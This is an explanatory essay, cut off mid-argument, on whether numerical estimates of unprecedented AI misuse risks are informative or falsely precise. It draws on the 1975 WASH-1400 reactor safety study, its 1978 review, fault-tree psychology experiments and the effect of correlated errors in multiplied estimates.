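# Whether numerical estimates of unprecedented AI misuse risks add information or false precision

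## What a numerical estimate of AI misuse risk is

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. Examples include fraud with a cloned voice and malicious software written with a chatbot's help. A biological weapon built on an AI model's advice would be among the gravest kinds. AI companies, regulators and insurers have to judge how large these dangers are, and they have to judge the gravest before any case has occurred. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model and estimate "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define those methods and that specialists do not agree on what they are.

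A numerical estimate of AI misuse risk is a probability, frequency or expected loss for a harmful event, with or without a range. Critics usually object to false precision, which means giving a number more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports.

### The same threat as a story and as a sum

A narrative scenario is a written account of how a harm could come about, without probabilities. Under its terrorism insurance programme, the US government sends insurers a scenario in which a car bomb scatters radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, hour and wind direction. The programme asks insurers to estimate their losses, but not the likelihood of the attack. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use this scenario as a template for AI risk because insurers must work out what they would pay even though no such attack has happened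 in any city. According to Jackson and colleagues, most writing on catastrophic AI risk also lacks probabilities, because scenarios have become sophisticated but methods for attaching probabilities to them remain scarce.

A quantitative risk model also begins with a scenario, but the analyst then breaks it into parts and puts a number on each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors, and their organisation, SaferAI, has built models of AI-assisted cyberattacks on this plan. In its simplest form the calculation is:

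*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Suppose 200 criminal groups try to extort money from hospitals by locking their records, and each group makes one attempt every two years on average. That gives 100 attempts a year. If 2% succeed, two hospitals a year lose access to their records, and if each success does $5 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

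That figure is the baseline, the risk without AI, and the uplift is the increase that AI assistance causes. If AI doubled the attempts to one per group per year and raised the success rate to 3%, the formula would give six successes and $30 million, an uplift of $20 million. Keeping the factors separate matters because AI might draw in new criminals, let existing ones work faster, or make each attempt more effective, and a defender would respond differently to each.

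The same threat can be described as a story. A criminal group uses a chatbot to write an email that appears to come from a hospital's payroll supplier. A clerk opens the attachment, and by morning the group has locked every patient record and demanded payment. The hospital turns ambulances away for a week and spends $5 million restoring its systems.

A reader can learn from the story how the attack works and where a defender could interrupt it, but not whether to expect it twice a year or once a century, or how much prevention would be worth buying. The figure "$10 million a year" leaves out the clerk and the ambulances, and because it measures only dollars, it also leaves out harm to patients. Jackson and colleagues want the two together for roughly this reason. They think a defensible risk limit requires numbers as well as scenarios, and that numbers alone do not give a coherent picture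 of the risk.

The expected annual loss doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller losses from rare, extreme ones. Two $5 million losses every year come to $10 million a year, and so does a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing $10 billion. Few governments would treat those as the same problem. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value insufficient for anyone who worries more about extreme losses than about average ones. She asks instead for the whole distribution, meaning the chance that losses exceed each possible level.

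A probability is meaningless until the event is defined. In the invented baseline, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time. If the year's 100 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Both figures describe the same threat. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for the law, because an AI system can look harmless under one definition of the event and dangerous if the event is "some AI interaction causes harm during the year".

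### Where the success rate comes from

Analysts usually arrive at a figure like 2% by decomposition, which means splitting one hard question into several narrower ones and combining the answers. They organise the work with two kinds of diagram, both long established in nuclear and aerospace engineering.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Put "the hospital loses its records" at the top. For that to happen, an intruder must get in and the backups must fail, so an AND gate joins those two conditions. The intruder can get in through the clerk's mistake or through a flaw in the hospital's software, so an OR gate joins those. If the clerk's mistake has a 10% chance and the flaw 5%, and neither affects the other, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. If the backups then fail 14% of the time, multiplication gives about 2%. (These figures are invented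 too.)

An event tree starts from a trigger, such as the clerk opening the attachment, and works forward through what could happen next. The antivirus software may or may not stop the program. If it doesn't, the staff may or may not notice the intruder. Each branch eventually ends in an outcome, ranging from no damage to a week without records. The analyst assigns probabilities at each fork and multiplies them along each branch.

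Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the right answer only if each one takes account of the earlier steps. Paté-Cornell states the rule as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). An intruder skilled enough to get past the antivirus software is probably also better than average at finding the backups, and an analyst who ignores this will get an answer that is too low. Murray and colleagues concede that specifying particular routes to success inevitably misses some, including routes that an expert's overall judgment might have covered. Models of this type can include an extra term for the missing routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

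### Frequency, belief, accuracy and precision

The 2% could be an observed frequency or a degree of belief, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. It would be an observed frequency if investigators had records of 5,000 attempts, 100 of them successful. If five specialists had instead discussed the matter and settled on 2%, the figure would be a measure of how strongly they expect success given what they know.

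An event that has never occurred has no observed frequency, so Paté-Cornell uses degrees of belief, which analysts call Bayesian probabilities. An analyst can base these on test data, expert judgment and the record of similar parts elsewhere. When the first nuclear power plants were new, for example, the best experience available came from the reactors in US Navy submarines.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes randomness from ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Not knowing which face of a die will come up is randomness, and not knowing what is printed on the faces is ignorance. Paté-Cornell holds that Bayesian probability can represent both. Lohn is less sure, because he thinks ignorance dominates for new catastrophic risks, and where it does, it may not be clear what a probability means or how to calculate it.

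Accuracy and precision are also easy to confuse. An accurate figure is close to the truth, while a precise one is exact or has a narrow range, and may be wrong. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses in AI-related complaints at $893,346,472. This figure is precise to the dollar and may be accurate as a total of reported losses. But it is probably much too low as a measure of what AI-assisted crime cost its victims, because the FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. A range of $1 billion to $20 billion would be far less precise but quite possibly more accurate.

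### Three complaints under one name

People who object to false precision may mean any of three things. The mildest objection is that a number has too many digits. If an analyst multiplies four rough guesses and reports $10,127,450, the extra digits come only from the arithmetic, and rounding to $10 million fixes the problem completely.

A range that is too narrow does more damage, because readers can't easily spot it. If each of the four factors in the invented baseline could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $120,000 to $810 million a year. Those extremes would require all four errors to push the estimate in the same direction. Errors often partly cancel, so the likely range is narrower, but "$8 million to $12 million" would still be indefensible.

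Murray and colleagues ask experts for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, then run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The ranges cover uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes, so they expect to understate the total risk where a few enormous losses account for most of it. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

The most radical objection is that no number is warranted, even a round one or a wide range. Carpenter and colleagues give a reason for this. They sort harmful events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. A probability presupposes a list of what could happen, and for advanced AI that list is incomplete, so they think probability loses much of its meaning there. But they still see a place for numbers. When somebody describes a new scenario, the event moves from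 the unimagined group to the imagined one, and underwriters can try to estimate its likelihood and the loss it would cause, as they already estimate losses for the Atlanta bomb. By this reasoning, the objection applies most strongly to an overall figure for "AI catastrophe" and less to an estimate for one attack that somebody has described in detail.

### How new is new

These criticisms apply more to some threats than to others, because threats differ in how unprecedented they are. Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people out of passwords or money, is a very familiar crime. The FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing and related spoofing in 2025, and 803 of them referred to AI. It also received 3,611 complaints of ransomware, the kind of software that locks the hospital's records in the example, and 16 of those referred to AI, with total losses of $0.

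That zero is not a measurement of harm, because some organisations report no loss figure and the FBI calls its overall ransomware loss rate artificially low. The AI counts are also very recent. *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (Help Net Security, 2026) noted that the report had never before had a section on AI in its nearly 25 years. The FBI's three-year comparison of victims over 60 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024 because the FBI did not collect them.

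For ordinary cybercrime, an analyst can take much of the baseline from records but has to rely largely on judgment for the uplift. Lohn agrees that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, though much remains unknown about attackers' motives and new methods. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks without advanced AI will become harder to identify as criminals build it into their work in ways that outsiders cannot see. If so, the baseline would also become harder to estimate.

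An AI-assisted chemical attack, such as the New York subway scenario that Carpenter and colleagues sketch, has only partial precedent. Terrorists have tried to make and use chemical weapons before, so analysts have a reference class, the set of past cases from which they infer how often a new one will occur. But the class is small, and its older cases date from before attackers could consult a capable AI model.

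An engineered pandemic is the extreme case because it has no precedent. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* lists using AI to create a bioweapon among the events whose probability nobody can measure, because they have happened too rarely or not at all. Both the baseline and the uplift are therefore matters of judgment. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. Thirty years without an event are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any constant annual chance up to about 10%. That figure also assumes the chance stays the same, whereas the worry is that AI will raise it.

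The main disagreement is about estimates for unprecedented misuse, since rounding can remove extra digits and ordinary cybercrime has left at least some records to debate. Some safety scientists and AI researchers hold that numbers for unprecedented events mislead the people who act on them. Others hold that explicit numbers, even rough ones, reveal disagreements among experts that narrative scenarios hide. A third group, including Lohn, wants analysts to express their ignorance numerically instead of folding it into a single probability.

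## The 1975 reactor safety study and the review that rejected its overall number

All three groups can cite the same precedent from nuclear engineering. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an estimate of the probability of a core melt, which no commercial reactor had ever had. In September 1978 a panel of seven scientists and engineers reported serious flaws in the calculation. In a January 1979 statement, ten weeks before part of a reactor core melted in Pennsylvania, the Commission withdrew its support for the overall figure but supported wider use of the method.

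### Why the government wanted a number

In 1957, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report called WASH-740 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and settled on about one chance in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. WASH-740 became a publicity problem for the AEC, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls it the favourite reading of antinuclear critics.

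Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, and the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put that figure in context, the AEC sought estimates of how likely such an accident was, and it got two sets. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second exercise combined judgment with failure data and produced figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The two sets differed by at least five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and at most thirteen. AEC staff considered the second set useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

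Manufacturers' figures were no more helpful. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when necessary at about one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figure "nonsense".

By 1972 a senator had asked for the unpublished update, and a federal court had ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental statements. That March, Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a study that would estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents. Rasmussen warned him that the result would be imprecise. Hanauer also had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

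The people who wanted the study had different uses for it. Saul Levine, who ran it daily, hoped for a tool that would help regulators settle technical disputes. The AEC's general manager hoped it would bury WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey added a comparison of nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts, which became the executive summary that later caused much trouble. The commissioners gave full approval in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. Wellock calls this estimate "more judgment than method", because Rasmussen had done little of the detailed work.

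### Calculating a core melt that had never happened

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the finished *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. The Commission had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission that January. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

By then, American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. Under the same 95% rule that limits the risk of biological attack after thirty years without one, that record excludes only rates above about one melt per 67 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average more than one melt a year. The operating record alone therefore provided very little evidence about whether reactors were safe.

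Rasmussen's team worked from past failures of pumps, pipes, valves and people. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it will melt if the cooling fails. The team drew event trees to trace what could follow a trigger such as a broken coolant pipe. They estimated the chance that each safety system, such as the emergency cooling, would fail by using fault trees, which combined failure rates for components with error rates for operators and maintenance workers. They then added up the chances of the paths that ended in a melt to get the total.

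They then calculated how a meltdown would affect people outside the plant, using 140,000 combinations of the size of the radioactive release, the weather and the number of people nearby. The table gives the main results.

| Event | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
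| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest figure calculated | about 1 in a billion |

The first row implies one chance in 200 of a melt each year across the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980. The team put the uncertainty on its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, so the core-melt estimate for a single reactor ranges from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per year.

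The estimate of one in 20,000 was fifty times the one in a million that regulators had long assumed for a meltdown. Wellock writes that the draft estimate of one in 17,000 "broke the spell" of the old number. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe or of the reactor vessel, but the team found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause accounted for more of the risk.

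The lower rows were reassuring because the team estimated that only about one core melt in 5,000 would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards, and that the most likely melt would kill nobody outside the plant.

### What the public heard

The executive summary led with comparisons between nuclear plants and other hazards. On one chart, the curve for 100 nuclear plants lay far below the curves for air crashes, fires, explosions and dam failures. According to the text, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. A table listed each American's yearly chance of dying as one in 4,000 for car accidents and one in 5 billion for reactor accidents. The summary also rated 100 reactors about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American city.

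These comparisons put car and aeroplane figures from records of deaths beside reactor figures from a model of deaths that had not occurred. The charts also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For an accident with one chance in a million per reactor-year, the team expected 170 extra cancers a year in an exposed population of ten million, where 17,000 a year was normal. Those cancers appeared in a separate table, and a footnote explained their absence from the charts. The factor of five appeared in small notes underneath the charts.

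The press release said that reactors were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to produce "fatal accidents", whereas the summary had made that comparison only for accidents with large numbers of fatalities. The Commission's chairman called the study a "soundly based and impressive work". None of the figures the Commission later quoted from the release had a range.

### The review of 1978

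Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear matters, wrote to the Commission about his misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the Commission set up a panel that included past critics and defenders of the study, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, said they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They judged the factor of five too small, but had no time to work out a better one and did not offer a guess.

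The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff (1974) had noticed part of this problem in the draft, and told Rasmussen that the study calculated uncertainties for its accident paths but only asserted the uncertainty of the final risk. Lewis and colleagues gave several reasons why the final range was too narrow. Some distributions rested on only a few data points. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred without widening the range, even though some reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that made one type of accident ten times less likely. The team's specialists on radiation and cancer agreed with one another more than the field did, because they did not represent the full spread of scholarly opinion. Readers of a finished report cannot tell whether its range comes from good evidence or from experts who think alike.

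### Three control rods

The most notorious calculation in WASH-1400 concerned common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together from a single cause. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables all three, the chance of losing them all is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the figure from multiplying the separate probabilities.

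Rasmussen's team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. Experiments put the failure probability for a single rod at 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. Nobody knew how often rods failed together, so the team made two simple models and treated their results as bounds.

In the first model the rods fail independently:

*lower bound = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²*

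In the second, whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that the other two fail with it:

*upper bound = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶*

The team then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two bounds multiplied together. This explains the name "square-root bounding model":

*estimate = √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹*

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which Lewis and colleagues round to 10⁻⁶. The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of about 500, and nothing in the evidence about control rods favours one average over the other. The team had assumed a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical when plotted in orders of magnitude, so its middle falls at 10⁻⁹, halfway between the exponents −12 and −6. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe in that distribution, or to think that the two models were equally far from the truth. They called the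 lower bound absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

Adding a fourth rod makes the flaw easier to see. If all four rods fail independently, the lower bound drops to 10⁻¹⁶, and if the upper bound stays at 10⁻⁶, the geometric mean falls to 10⁻¹¹. The estimated probability of failure is then a hundred times lower because of a model that ignores shared causes, which the exercise was meant to account for.

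This probably mattered less to the final result than its fame suggests. Lewis and colleagues say that it attracted so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined and critics could prove it wrong, whereas arguments over judgment tended to end in stalemate. They also describe a better way to estimate how often a reactor's whole shutdown system would fail. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, the only case of an inoperable system was one found during testing at a German reactor. Combined with assumptions about how often operators tested and needed the system, that gives a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. An error of that size is serious, but it is far smaller than a factor of 500.

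For cases like the control rods, Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to give a lower and an upper bound, with no best estimate between them, and to carry both bounds through the rest of the calculation. They added that bounds are useful only if they are not too wide, which excludes a lower bound like 10⁻¹².

### A fire, and the paths nobody drew

In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Lewis and colleagues call it the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor up to that time. A reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

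Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final report and put the chance that it could have led to a core melt at one in 300. Part of that calculation concerned four relief valves that had failed after five and a half hours. The team assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment, with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. The team calculated this percentage without looking into why the valves had failed. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same formula would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

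The fire also raised the question of whether the study had included every path to an accident. The AEC staff had warned in 1974 that the result was "only as good as human imagination", and Lewis and colleagues agreed that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. Their practical test was whether the missing paths could at least double the overall risk. Nobody had shown that a new path was that important in the three years since the study was published, which reassured some of the panel. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a member from Princeton, doubted that anyone could use the method on so complex a machine and be confident that the total risk from known and unknown paths was well below the limit set by experience. The panel as a whole was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to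 the risk as the study claimed.

Other errors raised the estimated risk. WASH-1400 gave operators little credit for the kind of improvisation that saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The team also "smoothed" its results by adding to the probability of each category of radioactive release 10% of the probability of neighbouring categories. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and remarked that it would have caused an outcry had it lowered the risk. Because there were errors in both directions and they could not weigh them, they declined to say whether the total was too high or too low.

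Outsiders had little chance of sorting this out. The report was nearly a foot thick, and some thirty pages on common-cause failure appeared twice, word for word, without warning. More seriously, it often failed to label which probabilities came from measurement, which from a model and which from someone's opinion. Lewis and colleagues regard peer review as the only quality control for such work, and they found that reviewers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish.

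### What the panel wanted to keep

The same panel called the method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more, and faster. Lewis and colleagues described WASH-1400 as the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They rejected the claim that event trees and fault trees are fundamentally flawed, because the trees are only a way of applying logic. They objected to the data, the statistics and the presentation.

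The reviewers thought the study's most useful product was its ranking of accident types. For one of the two reactors, the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. By 1978 the industry had dealt with the problem at the reactors that shared it. Engineers needed to know that the valve mattered more than other components, but it made little difference to them whether the total chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

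Lewis and colleagues also call probabilities that express a degree of belief "necessary and appropriate", provided that analysts label them and state their limits. Their example is a horse race, where the final odds reflect only the opinions of handicappers and gamblers but agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. They note that Rasmussen's specialists gave opinions only on individual steps, usually ones they knew from experience, and that nobody was asked for a personal probability of a core melt. They were concerned about steps where nobody had any experience, such as the failure of a nuclear pressure vessel. They wanted analysts to identify those steps clearly and to treat any result that depended on them with extra caution.

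Where data were thin, the panel recommended using the trees to map the possible accidents, stating the limits of knowledge, and giving bounds at most. It warned against "pressure to quantify" what nobody can quantify. But it also allowed numerical estimates "in the absence of any better information" if analysts qualified them properly, so both supporters and opponents of such estimates could quote the panel.

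### The policy statement of January 1979

The Commission accepted the findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the resulting policy statement to three congressional subcommittee chairmen on 18 January. In the statement, the Commission "withdraws any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and "does not regard as reliable" the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accident". But it "supports the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking", taking account of the panel's reservations. Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's name for this kind of quantitative analysis.

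The Commission tried to reconcile these positions in its instructions to staff. Staff could use the method to compare accident paths or designs if the cases were similar enough that weak data would not distort the comparison. They could not use it to estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem unless they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. The study's probabilities could not be the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of WASH-1400 would also receive the Lewis review.

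The decision's practical effect was harsher than its wording. Wellock's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, quotes a senior official's recollection that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough?

The nuclear industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had commissioned its own reviews. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the two sets of reviewers agreed on most points. They differed over failures to shut down and over whether the study's numbers were too high. Science Applications concluded that the numbers could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four, and were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

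Science Applications was not a disinterested judge, since the industry paid for its work and the firm had helped quantify the trees for WASH-1400. Like the firm, the AEC's regulatory staff had thought the core-melt frequency substantially too high. The parties could not agree on whether the number was too high or too low, but Science Applications agreed with the Lewis panel that the error range was much too small, even though the firm had reason to defend the study.

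On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had ranked this sort of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, among the main contributors to the risk, well ahead of the large pipe rupture that regulators had designed for.

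WASH-1400 had predicted this type of accident, though not this particular one. General Electric had already argued in the 1960s that the AEC's standard accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. But WASH-1400 included such mishaps in a ranking, and six months before the accident the Lewis panel complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that ranking. Regulators had the information and had not acted on it. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the method gradually regained favour.

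Three Mile Island is a much weaker test of the core-melt frequency. If the rate was one in 20,000, the 659 reactor-years of experience mentioned earlier had about a 3% chance of including at least one melt. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, the chance was about 15%. If the industry's factor of 12 applies to core melts, the rate was one in 240,000 and the chance was under 0.3%. A single accident cannot establish the rate or rule out the industry's correction, but this one was least likely under that correction.

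### Two lessons

The documents support rejecting the study's overall figure. Its stated range was too narrow, and officials used the number to reassure the public in a way that the evidence could not justify. Opponents of numerical estimates conclude that experts should not put an overall probability on an event without precedent, because regulators had to disown the last prominent attempt. But neither the Lewis panel nor the Commission concluded that analysts should stop calculating. The history before 1975 is also evidence against the idea that regulators would have been better off without the study. They already had an estimate of one in a million, which came from a poll of experts and had no model behind it, and the study's calculation, though flawed, gave them grounds to doubt that estimate.

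Supporters of numerical estimates draw the opposite lesson, that the work can be worth doing even if the total is wrong, because the parts show where the danger lies. SaferAI, for one, treats nuclear practice as a precedent for its models of AI misuse. The check valve and Three Mile Island both support this view. But the errors that distort a total can also distort a ranking. WASH-1400 ranked fire low, for example, and the Lewis panel did not believe it. An error that makes every path look ten times too safe leaves their order unchanged, but neglecting a common cause affects only some paths and can change the order.

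The precedent also depends on conditions that AI misuse only partly meets. Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of its pumps and valves, and experienced engineers to judge many of the remaining steps. It left out sabotage. A model of AI-assisted phishing can similarly draw on records, at least for its baseline. Most steps in a model of an engineered pandemic would resemble the pressure vessel, where the Lewis panel trusted expert opinion least.

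## The case that numbers for unprecedented events mislead

The Lewis panel criticised a single study, and a more careful team could have avoided many of the faults it found. Sceptics about numerical estimates of AI misuse think that even a careful team would mislead people by putting a figure on an unprecedented event, because the team can't know what it has left out or whether its model is right. Some add that a government should not restrict people on the basis of a guess.

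### Branches that nobody drew

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. One remedy is to add a branch labelled "all other problems" and estimate its share along with the rest. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 test of whether people give that branch enough weight.

The psychologists showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for everything else. The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch accounted for. Some students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and others saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.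 The psychologists later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

Anyone who noticed what was missing should have added its share to "all other problems". The right-hand column shows how large that branch should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
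|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full tree and 43% when they saw the first shortened tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. The second result matters more for risk estimates because it suggests that an analyst who forgets a path will underestimate the total risk as well as misallocate it.

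Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have made, while students given the same fault tree made 16%. With so few mechanics, the difference could be chance, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern. People who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little, but they were more accurate and less biased. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) attribute much of the error to availability, the habit of judging a cause likely when examples of it come easily to mind.

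A car that won't start is also an easy case, because mechanics have seen nearly every cause, whereas nobody has seen the causes of an AI-assisted pandemic. If the car experiment is any guide, an analyst who estimated the term for missing routes, which SaferAI set to zero, would probably choose too small a number.

The best reply is that the experiment doesn't compare trees with narrative scenarios. A scenario usually follows a single path, so it leaves out more than a pruned tree does, and it has no branch for "all other problems". With a tree, a reviewer who knows that people give that branch too little probability can ask for a larger figure and see how the total changes. For ransomware, an analyst can also check the sum of the paths against the number of attacks that victims report, although no such check exists for a pandemic. Analysts forget defences as well as attacks. A model that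 omits the clerk who gets suspicious and rings the supplier will overstate the risk, just as WASH-1400 gave too little credit to operators who improvise.

### Errors that move together

The enormous range in the hospital example is less worrying if the errors partly cancel, as they often do. But that depends on the errors being independent, and a sceptic can fairly ask why they should be.

Suppose a model multiplies estimates for five steps, each known to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale they add up like the steps of a random walk, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 3^√5, or 12. If the errors all go the same way, the product could be off by a factor of up to 3^5, or 243.

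*independent errors: 3 to the power √5 ≈ 12*

*errors that move together: 3⁵ = 243*

Take a central estimate of one in 100,000. With independent errors the range runs from about one in 1.2 million to one in 8,600. With errors that move together it runs from one in 24 million to one in 410. A government might reasonably ignore a risk at the bottom of the second range and would treat the top as an emergency. Partial dependence does a good deal of damage too. A correlation of only 0.2 between each pair of errors raises the factor from 12 to 27, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 70. (These figures assume log-normal errors, the same convention that Rasmussen's team used.)

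The estimates for different steps can all be wrong in the same direction, even if the steps themselves are unrelated. An analyst who overrates chatbots will probably overrate them at writing the false email, evading the antivirus software and finding the backups. Five specialists who have read the same test results may share the mistake. This differs from the problem with the control rods in WASH-1400, which was that pieces of equipment could fail together.

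The factor of 3 is itself a judgment, and experts tend to make such ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which seven eminent geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Seven independent, well-calibrated ranges would all miss once in 128 tries on average. The result alone doesn't show whether the ranges were too narrow or the engineers shared an error.

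A modeller has two decent answers. The first is to use a single variable for how much AI helps a criminal in all five steps, and to publish the wider range that results. The second, which supporters of WASH-1400 use to defend its rankings, is that a comparison can be right even when the total is wrong. A safeguard that halves the chance of the third step halves the product of all five, whatever the other four numbers are, so a model whose total is off by a factor of 200 may still help someone choose between two safeguards.

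Checking an estimated total against a fixed limit requires precision when the two are close. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of an aircraft system that may develop a dangerous fault at most once in a million flight hours. If analysts estimate the rate at 0.8 per million hours, underestimating it by more than 0.2 per million means they pass an unsafe design. A total built from five guesses, each good to within a factor of 3, is too imprecise for such a decision.

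### When the model itself is wrong

The ranges above still assume that the model has the right structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drop that assumption. When a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it gives the probability only on condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is:

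*P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)*

Say a model puts an attack at one in a million, the model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. Then:

*P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001*

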